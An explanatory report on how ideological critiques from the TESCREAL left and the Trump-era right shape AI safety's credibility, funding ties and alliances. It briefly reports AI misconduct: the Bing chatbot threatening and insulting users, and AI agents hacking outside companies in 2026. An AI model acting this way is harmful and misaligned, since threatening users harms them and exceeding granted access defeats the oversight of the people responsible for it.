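# How ideological critiques of AI safety affect its credibility and its alliances

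## AI safety and the movements it is grouped with

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing advanced AI from causing serious harm, above all through loss of human control or misuse. Much of the technical work is on alignment, getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Other people in the field test models for dangerous abilities or draft laws and treaties. Much of the field is concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley has one of the bleakest views. It holds that extinction is the default outcome of building machines smarter than people, and that developers should stop until someone has solved alignment.

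AI ethics is a neighbouring field with different priorities. Its researchers study the harms of AI systems already in use, such as bias, surveillance, exploitation of labour and concentration of power. For example, they might measure whether a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with black women than with white men, or investigate the pay of workers who label training data.

Critics on the left and right ask the public to judge AI safety by the movements associated with it. The best-known name for these movements is TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym in 2023, according to *TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. Gebru and Torres trace the movements to twentieth-century eugenics,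 while American officials who attack AI safety mostly mention only effective altruism. Whether these groupings are accurate is a separate question from whether they have changed how people receive AI safety, since even an inaccurate label can do a lot of damage.

### The seven movements and tech libertarianism

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed present human limits on lifespan, intelligence and the body. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* describes hoped-for improvements ranging from indefinitely long lives to new senses such as echolocation. Some transhumanists believe that medicine will one day end ageing, and pay a company to freeze their bodies in case they die before then.

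In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres goes through all seven movements and treats the next three as variations on transhumanism. Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism. The philosopher Max More led it, and in *The Extropian Principles* (1998) he presented it as one "brand" of transhumanist thinking. Extropians believe in perpetual progress, with no natural limit to human life or intelligence.

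Singularitarians look forward to the singularity, the moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and technology changes faster than people can understand. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who founded the institute now called MIRI, gave the word a narrower sense: an activist commitment to bringing about the singularity for the benefit of all humanity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses it more loosely, for his own vision of technology improving the world. Singularitarians typically believe that a single self-improving machine could solve the other problems, including ageing. Cosmism, as the acronym uses the term, comes mostly from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whose manifesto predicts that humans will merge with technology and that many minds will leave biology behind and live in virtual worlds.

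Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong. Its members try to reason better, mainly by assigning probabilities to their beliefs and revising them as evidence comes in. As an example of where this can lead, Torres cites Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person for fifty years would be better than letting some vast number of people each get an eyelash in the eye.

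Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Many of its early members believed that a graduate could do more good by taking a job on Wall Street and giving away much of the salary than by working for a charity. Longtermism developed within EA. William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, defines it as the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, and uses "strong longtermism" for the bolder claim that nothing else matters as much. The bolder claim rests on very large estimates of how many people could live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that there could be 10^58 people living in computer simulations. With that many future lives at stake, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs almost any benefit to people now alive.

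Critics often group tech libertarianism with the TESCREAL movements, though it has no letter in the acronym. Tech libertarians, who are common among technology investors and founders, believe governments should leave technology and markets largely alone. The extropians held an extreme form of this view. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, described them as libertarians who wanted to privatise the oceans and the air, and Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, gave the reasoning that air is dirty because nobody owns it. Accelerationism is a closely related view today. It holds that developers should build AI as fast as possible and that safety rules mostly do harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who for a while listed himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList", calls developing AI a moral obligation. Accelerationists and AI safety advocates disagree on almost every question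 of regulation, but Torres puts both in the bundle as two responses to a shared hope that advanced technology will bring utopia.

### How the links formed

In 1988, More and a friend, T.O. Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy* in 50 copies. An e-mail list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994. Goertzel, who knew some of the extropians, thought the vast majority were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. He thought their mixture of technological optimism and libertarian politics set them apart. Bostrom wrote to the e-mail list, and Yudkowsky was one of the younger extropians. According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky traced his libertarianism to a childhood in which well-meaning adults had tried to help him and done harm.

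In 2000 Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which has called itself MIRI since 2013. According to MIRI, the founders wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky realised only in the next few years that such a machine might not share human values. So the first organisation to work on alignment grew directly out of singularitarianism, but turned against the part of its programme that sought to hasten such AI.

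The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with Yudkowsky as the other main writer. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* reproduces an early list of contributors that also includes Bostrom and the transhumanist Anders Sandberg. Yudkowsky's posts became the starting material for LessWrong in February 2009. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he had made less progress on AI safety than he wanted and decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought the work required, hoping to find and train more researchers. Some of the site's first users came from his transhumanist mailing list. This history supports the critics' claim that a rationalist movement was created partly to staff AI safety.

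Effective altruism, by contrast, began with global poverty, and two of its early projects, GiveWell and Giving What We Can, were not about AI. A group of people in finance set up GiveWell, which evaluates charities, in 2007. MacAskill and Toby Ord, both philosophers at Oxford, launched Giving What We Can in November 2009, asking members to pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. According to Giving What We Can, 64 people joined within a year and pledged $21 million between them.

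The two streams came together partly through argument and partly through money. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could be very hard to control, and it brought that argument to readers well beyond the blogs. The money came from Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). In 2016 it gave Yudkowsky's institute $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the technical research it had reviewed. It gave another $3.75 million in October 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and the total had passed $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

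Open Philanthropy (2017) made a much larger grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, committing $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. The published reasons bear directly on credibility, since the funder argued that organisations like OpenAI would be essential for raising the "profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk. The same page disclosed personal ties that critics could readily use. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Scribner (2026) notes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that *Time* magazine found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, though neither sibling has identified as an effective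 altruist.

The FTX scandal came next. Sam Bankman-Fried had joined a Wall Street trading firm after a conversation with MacAskill, planning to give his earnings away. He later founded the trading company Alameda Research and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and became EA's most famous donor. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, made grants for AI safety among other causes. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay because billions of dollars of their money had gone to Alameda. The exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

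On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who were known for their neural network research well before LessWrong existed. The TESCREAL label fits the field's founders and early funders much better than it fits these signatories.

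Some of the old ties have since broken. The investor Peter Thiel, a libertarian who had helped to fund Yudkowsky's work, said in a lecture in September 2025 that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*. The financial tie to EA has lasted. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and Coefficient Giving (2025) listed among its achievements that it had "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security from 2015 on, alongside malaria vaccines and better conditions for farm animals. Puel (2026), in *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?*, cites an estimate that Anthropic, newly listed on the stock market, could steer up to $156 billion into philanthropy, but it is not yet known how much of that would go to AI safety.

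### Bundle critiques and criticism on the merits

In a bundle critique, critics judge AI safety by the ideologies, people and funders they group it with, instead of by its arguments about AI. Torres's article in Truthdig is a clear example. It counts anyone with links to more than one of the seven movements as a "TESCREAList", places Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Elon Musk and Bankman-Fried under that label, and presents the warnings of extinction as a product of their shared worldview. A reader could accept all of this and learn something about where the warnings came from, but still not know whether a very capable AI system would stay under human control.

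Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky in late 2008, by contrast, was about the substance of AI risk. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI system might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson doubted this and expected progress to come from many innovations spread over many projects. If Hanson was right, one of the main routes to catastrophe is much less likely. Hanson had founded the blog on which they argued and belonged to the same circle as Yudkowsky, so he could not have been objecting to the people Yudkowsky associated with.

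A rough way to tell a criticism on the merits from a bundle critique is to imagine that somebody with none of these connections had made the same claim about AI. Only a criticism on the merits would still apply. Plenty of writing contains both kinds. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, treats rationalism, longtermism, philanthropy and AI safety as one "EA formation", which is a bundle. But he also complains that its members are good at expressing uncertainty within a model and bad at doubting the model itself. That complaint is on the merits, since an estimate of extinction risk could have this fault whoever made it.

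### Measuring credibility and alliances

Credibility here means that people believe AI safety researchers and advocates and are willing to join them. Surveys of the public and of machine-learning researchers can measure trust. Applications for jobs and training programmes indicate willingness to join, as do the reasons people give for staying away. Evidence of coalition building includes papers co-written by AI safety and AI ethics researchers, statements signed by people from both fields, and laws that both support.

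These measures need not move together, since a person can fear AI and also distrust effective altruists. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. That figure measures belief in the danger, but not trust in the people who have warned of it longest.

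The timing of the bundle critique makes its effect on any of these numbers even harder to measure. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and according to MIRI, its success set off a much wider discussion of extinction risk. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced threats and insults in conversations with users. The acronym TESCREAL and the extinction statement both began circulating that year. Any difference between opinion in 2021 and opinion in 2024 therefore reflects the combined effect of a fraud, a leap in technology, a run of alarming incidents and a critique, some of which should have hurt AI safety's standing and others helped it.

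The same difficulty arose in September 2026, when the Trump administration began attacking EA by name. According to Forlini, worry about AI seems to have grown afterwards. The attacks might have backfired. But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were issuing loud warnings in the same weeks, so worry might equally have grown faster without the attacks.

A randomised experiment would avoid the problem of timing by showing the critique to half of a sample and something neutral to the other half, then comparing how much each group trusts AI safety researchers. But it would measure only the effect of reading the critique once, which may be quite different from the effect of hearing it for years from trusted colleagues and politicians.

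## The case that AI safety belongs to one ideology with eugenic roots

Gebru and Torres made the fullest version of the bundle critique in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. They ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that could do most or all of the intellectual work people do. They argue that the goal, many of the people and much of the early money came from a family of ideologies with roots in eugenics, and that AI safety belongs to the same family.

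The acronym TESCREAL started as a way to save space. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation, Torres recalls that listing everyone's affiliations made the draft unmanageable. Bostrom alone was a transhumanist, a former extropian, a close colleague of the cosmist Goertzel and a founder of longtermism. His institute at Oxford also shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru says she expected an indirect link between eugenics and AGI and was surprised to find a direct one.

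The critics' case combines claims about history, motives and power, which need different evidence. Old books and mailing lists can show where an idea came from, but not what motivates an engineer at OpenAI. Neither an idea's origins nor people's motives show how much control these movements have over research money or government policy.

### Descent from eugenics

Eugenics was a movement to improve human heredity by controlling who had children. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Francis Galton argued that people inherit their abilities and that well-chosen marriages could produce a highly gifted race within several generations. Later eugenicists turned to force. From 1909 to 1979, California sterilised people it considered unfit, and Nazi Germany used California's programme as a template.

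According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated guide to the paper, the biologist Julian Huxley gave transhumanism its name in 1957, writing that humanity could "transcend itself". Two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres therefore treat modern transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics. First-wave eugenicists tried to change whole populations over generations, while those in the second wave hope to change people within a single generation, through genetic engineering and other technologies. Torres calls this "liberal eugenics" because it leaves the choices to individuals, not the state, but doubts that it would stay liberal in practice.

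The other six movements connect to eugenics through transhumanism. The link is easy to document for extropianism and singularitarianism, since transhumanists founded both. It is much weaker for effective altruism, which began with global poverty and is linked to transhumanism only by the people and arguments it picked up later.

Gebru and Torres also argue that the old attitudes survived, and Globaia lists some of their evidence. In 1996 leading extropians ranked races by intelligence on the movement's mailing list, while other members worried that journalists would call them racists and neo-Nazis. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk listed nuclear war alongside "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children than intelligent ones. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system called PELTIV that scored people by their expected long-term value.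 Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that it deducted points for an IQ of 100 and added them only for an IQ above 120. People working on poverty or climate change got low scores, and people working on AI got the highest.

These examples are damaging. The PELTIV score is especially hard to dismiss because it came from one of EA's central organisations, not from an individual on a mailing list. But Gebru and Torres describe such attitudes as pervasive, and a collection of bad examples cannot establish how common those attitudes are. Torres recalls finding instances everywhere once they started looking, but that kind of search would turn up something in almost any large group. A fairer test would compare random samples of people in AI safety and other computer scientists.

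### The people and the money

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) reports that Gebru and Torres read histories of eugenics and the movements' own writings, and used investigative journalism to trace financial ties. They found the same people in several of the movements and the same donors behind many of the organisations.

Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, approached Thiel after the Singularity Summit and got him to invest during a meeting at Thiel's mansion. Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. In 2015 Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to found OpenAI. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding in 2021, including $500 million from Bankman-Fried's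 companies and more from Tallinn and Moskovitz. Campaigners for regulation have rich donors too. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, links to a report that one cryptocurrency tycoon gave $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants strict safety rules for AI.

This is solid evidence that a small circle of wealthy people paid for early work on both AGI and its dangers, but weaker evidence of what they believed. Thiel's money for Yudkowsky was a donation, but his stake in DeepMind and Bankman-Fried's in Anthropic were investments that someone with no opinion about the singularity might have made.

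### Whether the ideology drives the race

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies share ancestry and donors, and also that they set the goal of AGI and still drive the race to reach it. They say believers in each of the seven expect technology to bring either paradise or doom. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, wrote of abolishing suffering throughout the universe, and Kurzweil wrote of eradicating illness. Bostrom warned that doom was the default outcome if AGI did not share human values, but still wanted somebody to build an AGI that did. According to Torres, accelerationists and "doomers" such as Yudkowsky differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone.

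Gebru and Torres also find a shared habit of adding up benefits and harms across enormous populations. For instance, Bostrom wrote that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind" if it left humanity's long-term future intact.

There is good evidence that these ideas reached the founders of the big AI companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a 2007 book edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, and Goertzel wanted such a machine to be "transhuman". Musk took Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence seriously before helping to found OpenAI. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) draws on a *New York Times* profile to report that in 2007 Dario Amodei had just read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and told a friend that the singularity could come within their lifetimes.

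Today, the market for AI is large enough to keep companies racing whether or not they believe in a posthuman future. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, after which Microsoft raised its investment in OpenAI to a reported $10 billion. Torres accepts that profit matters, but called the ideology "no less integral" in Truthdig. This can't be settled, because nobody can test whether the companies would have behaved differently if their founders had never read Kurzweil.

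Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AI do not hold these views, and that some don't realize how close their work is to them. Their claim is about the people who set the goals and provide the money. This is fairer to ordinary researchers, but it makes the claim harder to test. A survey showing that most AI engineers have never heard of cosmism would not count against it, so the evidence has to come from what founders and funders say and do.

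Some writers on the left suspect those founders and funders of bad faith. Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, argues that tech industrialists' warnings about rogue AI conceal reactionary aims. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* in *The New Republic*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite took up EA because it justified the oligarchy they wanted for themselves. This is hard to reconcile with Torres's account, in which the believers mean what they say. A sincere believer and a cynic might both fund an AI company and warn that AI could kill everyone, so donations don't show who is sincere. Cases where acting on the belief is expensive would be more revealing, such as MIRI's demand that developers stop, which no AI company could profit from obeying.

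### Why Gebru and Torres think nobody can build a safe AGI

The paper's engineering argument does not depend on any link to Galton's eugenics. Engineers normally test a product against the job it has to do. A program that detects a crop disease has a defined task, so its makers can decide how many errors are acceptable and check it in the fields where farmers will use it. AGI has no such task, so nobody could write a complete set of tests for it. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", while Peter Voss, who says he helped to coin the term, means a computer that matches the cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated person.

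Gebru and Torres give the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems and do much else. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got the model to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism. The size of general systems adds to the problem, because developers are less likely to know what is in their training data. In December 2023 the makers of LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images used to train popular image generators, took it down after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it.

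Gebru and Torres see "safe AGI" as part of the AGI project, not a check on it. They argue that by presenting AGI as a safety problem, a company can describe itself as humanity's protector while it releases unsafe products and gathers power. They want researchers to work on defined tasks instead, such as translating a particular language. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which cites their paper, also urges the field to give up AGI as its guiding aim.

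This is the only part of the paper that would survive if the history turned out to be wrong, since it applies to any general-purpose system, whoever builds it. Developers do test such systems for individual dangers, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Passing those tests cannot show that the model is safe for everything people will do with it, so Gebru and Torres are right that there is no general guarantee. But the tests can still catch particular dangers, which matters a good deal if companies are going to build general systems anyway.

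The argument also brings them closer to some AI safety advocates than the acronym suggests, since MIRI wants developers to stop too. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) argues that this agreement matters little. Torres notes that Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 to cover anything that would prevent a future of digital posthumans spread across the universe. On that definition, never building superintelligence would be a catastrophe, and an "aligned" AI would deliver the posthuman future. Torres therefore describes the aims of AI safety, "as traditionally conceived", as broadly in favour of human extinction.

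Torres has a point about the early literature, since Yudkowsky did hope for a "glorious transhumanist future". But Bostrom's definition covered extinction as well as the loss of humanity's potential, and someone can fear extinction without caring about that potential. A parent who signs a petition because they do not want their children to die is worried about existential risk in the ordinary sense. Torres's argument depends heavily on the words "as traditionally conceived", and as the field grows, we can infer less about its members from its founders' views.

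### A test on published research

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) worked with Serena Oduro to test whether AI safety's supposed eugenic roots show up in what its researchers study. They start from the claim that the field has these roots and argue that its neglect of racism follows from them and is "not an accident." To measure that neglect, they used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on titles and abstracts.

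Silva and Oduro found that AI safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking AI ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none made it a central topic or named Black communities. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro also looked at the frameworks in which AI companies say which dangers would make them add safeguards. Most have no trigger for racial discrimination, though those of the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere do.

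Some of this gap comes from the method. Each paper could go into only one category, and the definition of AI ethics included research on discrimination, so a paper about racist chatbots would usually count as ethics even if concern for safety motivated it. Another result, less affected by this problem, is that only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm as a safety issue. That supports the view that researchers now use the word "safety" for a narrow set of dangers, but it does not show that eugenics is the reason. A division of labour between neighbouring fields could produce similar numbers. Specialists in computer security, for example, also write mostly about attackers and rarely about race.

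### Who should be heard, funded and consulted

If the case is right, it suggests that AI safety experts deserve less trust and influence than they have. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers think these ideologies undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of alignment work. Others call this guilt by association, and Brennan questions whether the label is informative at all.

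Gebru's complaint is mainly about money. More than ten years before the paper, an acquaintance told her that Thiel had urged an EA conference to make AI its first priority. She thought the idea was ridiculous but could ignore it because its supporters were on the fringe of her field. Then companies such as Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, and she came to feel they were preventing her from doing her job. The paper describes a similar problem at Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages. It lost potential investors who believed OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the big companies' models performed poorly in those languages.

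Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, complains that journalists, many of them knowing little about the worldview behind warnings about AI, keep giving a platform to people who issue them, such as Bostrom, MIRI's Nate Soares and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Torres was active in the movement from 2009 to 2019 and has written a great deal about existential risk. That makes the testimony valuable, though it is strongest on what the older members believed. In September 2026, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues recommended other writers to anxious readers in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026). They say that policymakers "who should know better" are falling for Big Tech's narrative.

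Torres also hopes to reach those policymakers directly. In *Humor and Dread*, Torres (2026) describes talks with about 15 academics and activists on founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute". Torres thought the new progressive members of Congress would be open to its advice after the November midterm elections.

The movements' power is easier to study than their leaders' private beliefs, because grants and laws leave records. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million and treats it as a sign of how predictions about superintelligence steer resources. Some critics think the talk about AGI matters as much as the money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that promises of salvation and warnings of doom both help justify leaving control of AGI to a few people. The AI Now Institute's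 *The AGI Mythology* adds that AGI comes to seem inevitable, which gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the systems people already use.

The evidence on that last point is mixed. Silva and Oduro cite 2025 state measures in California and New York as signs that politicians have moved towards preventing catastrophes. If so, governments have acted on the warnings, though not in the way many AI ethics researchers wanted. A separate dispute is whether governments would otherwise have done more about present harms.

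### The argument over effective altruism's money

By late 2026, much of the left's criticism had shifted from eugenics to Anthropic and its wealth. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), published shortly before the company went public, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warns that the listing will send billions of dollars to EA. Torres, who also calls EA a cult, doubts that its leaders can be trusted with the money. Torres's main example is Bankman-Fried, but the article also mentions a country house near Oxford that an EA organisation bought for about $18.5 million, and a budget of up to $10 million for promoting MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

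Expensive houses are a fair reason to ask how a charity spends its donations, but they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The description of Anthropic is also too strong, because a company that answers to shareholders has reasons for its actions beyond any ties the Amodeis have to EA.

Adam Becker, a journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that hopes of settling Mars and of an approaching singularity rest on bad physics and careless extrapolation. He says these hopes appeal to billionaires because they promise endless growth. Becker shares much of Torres's distaste for the people involved, but his doubts about runaway machine intelligence don't depend on who predicted it.

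Jacob Davis makes the most detailed case about funding, in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). Coefficient Giving granted roughly $840 million in 2025, of which nearly $490 million went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. Davis judges this by EA's own rule that donors should look for important, neglected and tractable problems. He leaves importance aside, but doubts that AI safety is tractable, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for making advanced AI safe. He also doesn't think it is neglected, now that investors have valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion. He concludes that much of the money supports conferences, fellowships and think tanks for a small, self-selecting community.

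Davis also argues that safety research often makes AI more capable. For example, training models on human feedback was meant to help with alignment, and it has also made them much more useful as products. This objection is serious regardless of who funds the research, and some effective altruists make it themselves.

His point about neglect is less convincing. A company's stock market value reflects the profits investors expect from selling AI, and is a poor measure of how much anyone spends on making it safe. The grant figures do show that existential risk now comes well ahead of global health at EA's largest funder. To tell whether the money stays inside one community, we would need to know what share of grantees already belonged to EA when they applied.

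## The case from the American right that AI safety is a hostile ideology

Critics on the American right accuse effective altruists of trying to stop the race to AGI that Gebru and Torres blame them for helping to start. These critics say that a small, wealthy movement, whose values most Americans would reject, uses talk of extinction to persuade Washington to hold back American companies while China catches up. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and David Sacks made many of these arguments before the Trump administration took them up in September 2026.

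### Andreessen's enemies and Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), Andreessen credits technology and free markets with almost all human progress. He argues that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and calls such deaths "a form of murder". His list of enemies, which he says are bad ideas rather than bad people, includes "existential risk" and "tech ethics", along with sustainability, social responsibility and "trust and safety", the industry's name for policing abuse on its platforms. He considers these all names for a single campaign against technology that has lasted sixty years. The list puts AI safety and AI ethics researchers on the same side, a grouping many of them would not expect.

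Andreessen has embraced effective accelerationism, whose name is a play on effective altruism. According to a hostile account in Techdirt, its followers see a choice to "accelerate or die" and dismiss doubters as "decels" or "doomers". They have a point that if AI will cure diseases, delay will harm people, and anyone who proposes a slowdown should count them. But the argument depends on the AI doing what its makers want. Someone who doubts this could still agree with everything Andreessen says about past technology and want to wait.

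Sacks focused more on funding. In November 2025, while advising Trump on AI, he argued on X that public distrust of the technology was manufactured. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires, including Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of tech culture who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium and traces much of their money to a small circle of donors.

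The grants to MIRI and OpenAI show that the donors exist, but it is much less clear that the donors created the distrust. Fortune points out that people can dislike AI because it threatens their jobs or privacy. Some of the money also pays for technical research that the public never reads. Sacks would need evidence that people who saw the groups' messages grew more worried than people who did not.

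### The campaign of September 2026

Pressure for a slowdown had been building inside the AI companies. Pirate Wires (2026), which is critical of effective altruism, reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their employers down. In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'Attempted Coup'* that two safety researchers also announced that they had left Google DeepMind.

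Then the heads of the AI companies joined in. Over the weekend of 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which developers make models more capable. Altman, Hassabis and Musk also called for a slowdown, after several episodes in which AI agents had hacked outside companies.

Trump answered on Monday, 14 September, in a Truth Social post quoted in *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel", and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. The same day he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax. The administration was less united on policy than this suggests. Moments before Trump's post, Vice President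 JD Vance had told reporters that the best way to regulate AI would be a consensus between Congress and the administration.

Trump's officials have attacked AI safety as an ideology. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a deep-rooted, "pretty dystopian" ideology. Forlini also quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Hegseth's words probably date from February, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over limits on military use of the company's models. If so, officials were already accusing Anthropic of effective altruism in a dispute that was not about effective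 altruism.

On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported on the news site Semafor that the administration was using memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Conservative writers took up the theme. The next day, *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026) tied Anthropic to Bankman-Fried, effective altruism's most notorious donor.

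The following week, a memo that made Amodei its main target circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that a Trump political adviser from outside the White House wrote it. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The memo also brings up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without directly connecting any of them to Amodei. It gives many reasons to dislike effective altruists but does not address whether AI agents are likely to escape human control.

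Neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, despite their old ties to Open Philanthropy. Daniela told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Torres, on the left, still counts Dario among "the very first EAs". The memo makes the bigger claim that he was one of the people who built the EA network, and Trump's allies went further still, casting him as a founding father of the movement.

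Amodei was the target even though Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also asked for a slowdown. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw him as an easy foil because of his politics as well as his focus on safety. Months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting with the president, White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little ..." for Trump. Effective altruists are easy to caricature for similar reasons. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of them leaned left. She suggests that Trump and other opponents of regulation attack the movement to discredit wider worries about AI before Congress can legislate on them.

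The administration still prepared for very capable AI after the hoax remark. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that on 4 October Trump put his director of national intelligence in charge of a new group that also includes Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Conservative columnists also kept attacking the movement. In December, Atwell criticised it in *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (2026) for what he saw as its human cost.

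### Sankar's argument about who decides

The most developed version of the case is an essay by Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military and other customers. The online magazine *The Free Press* published it on 14 September, the day of Trump's post. The magazine's editors presented it as a counterweight to warnings they had just run from writers including Kokotajlo and the historian Niall Ferguson.

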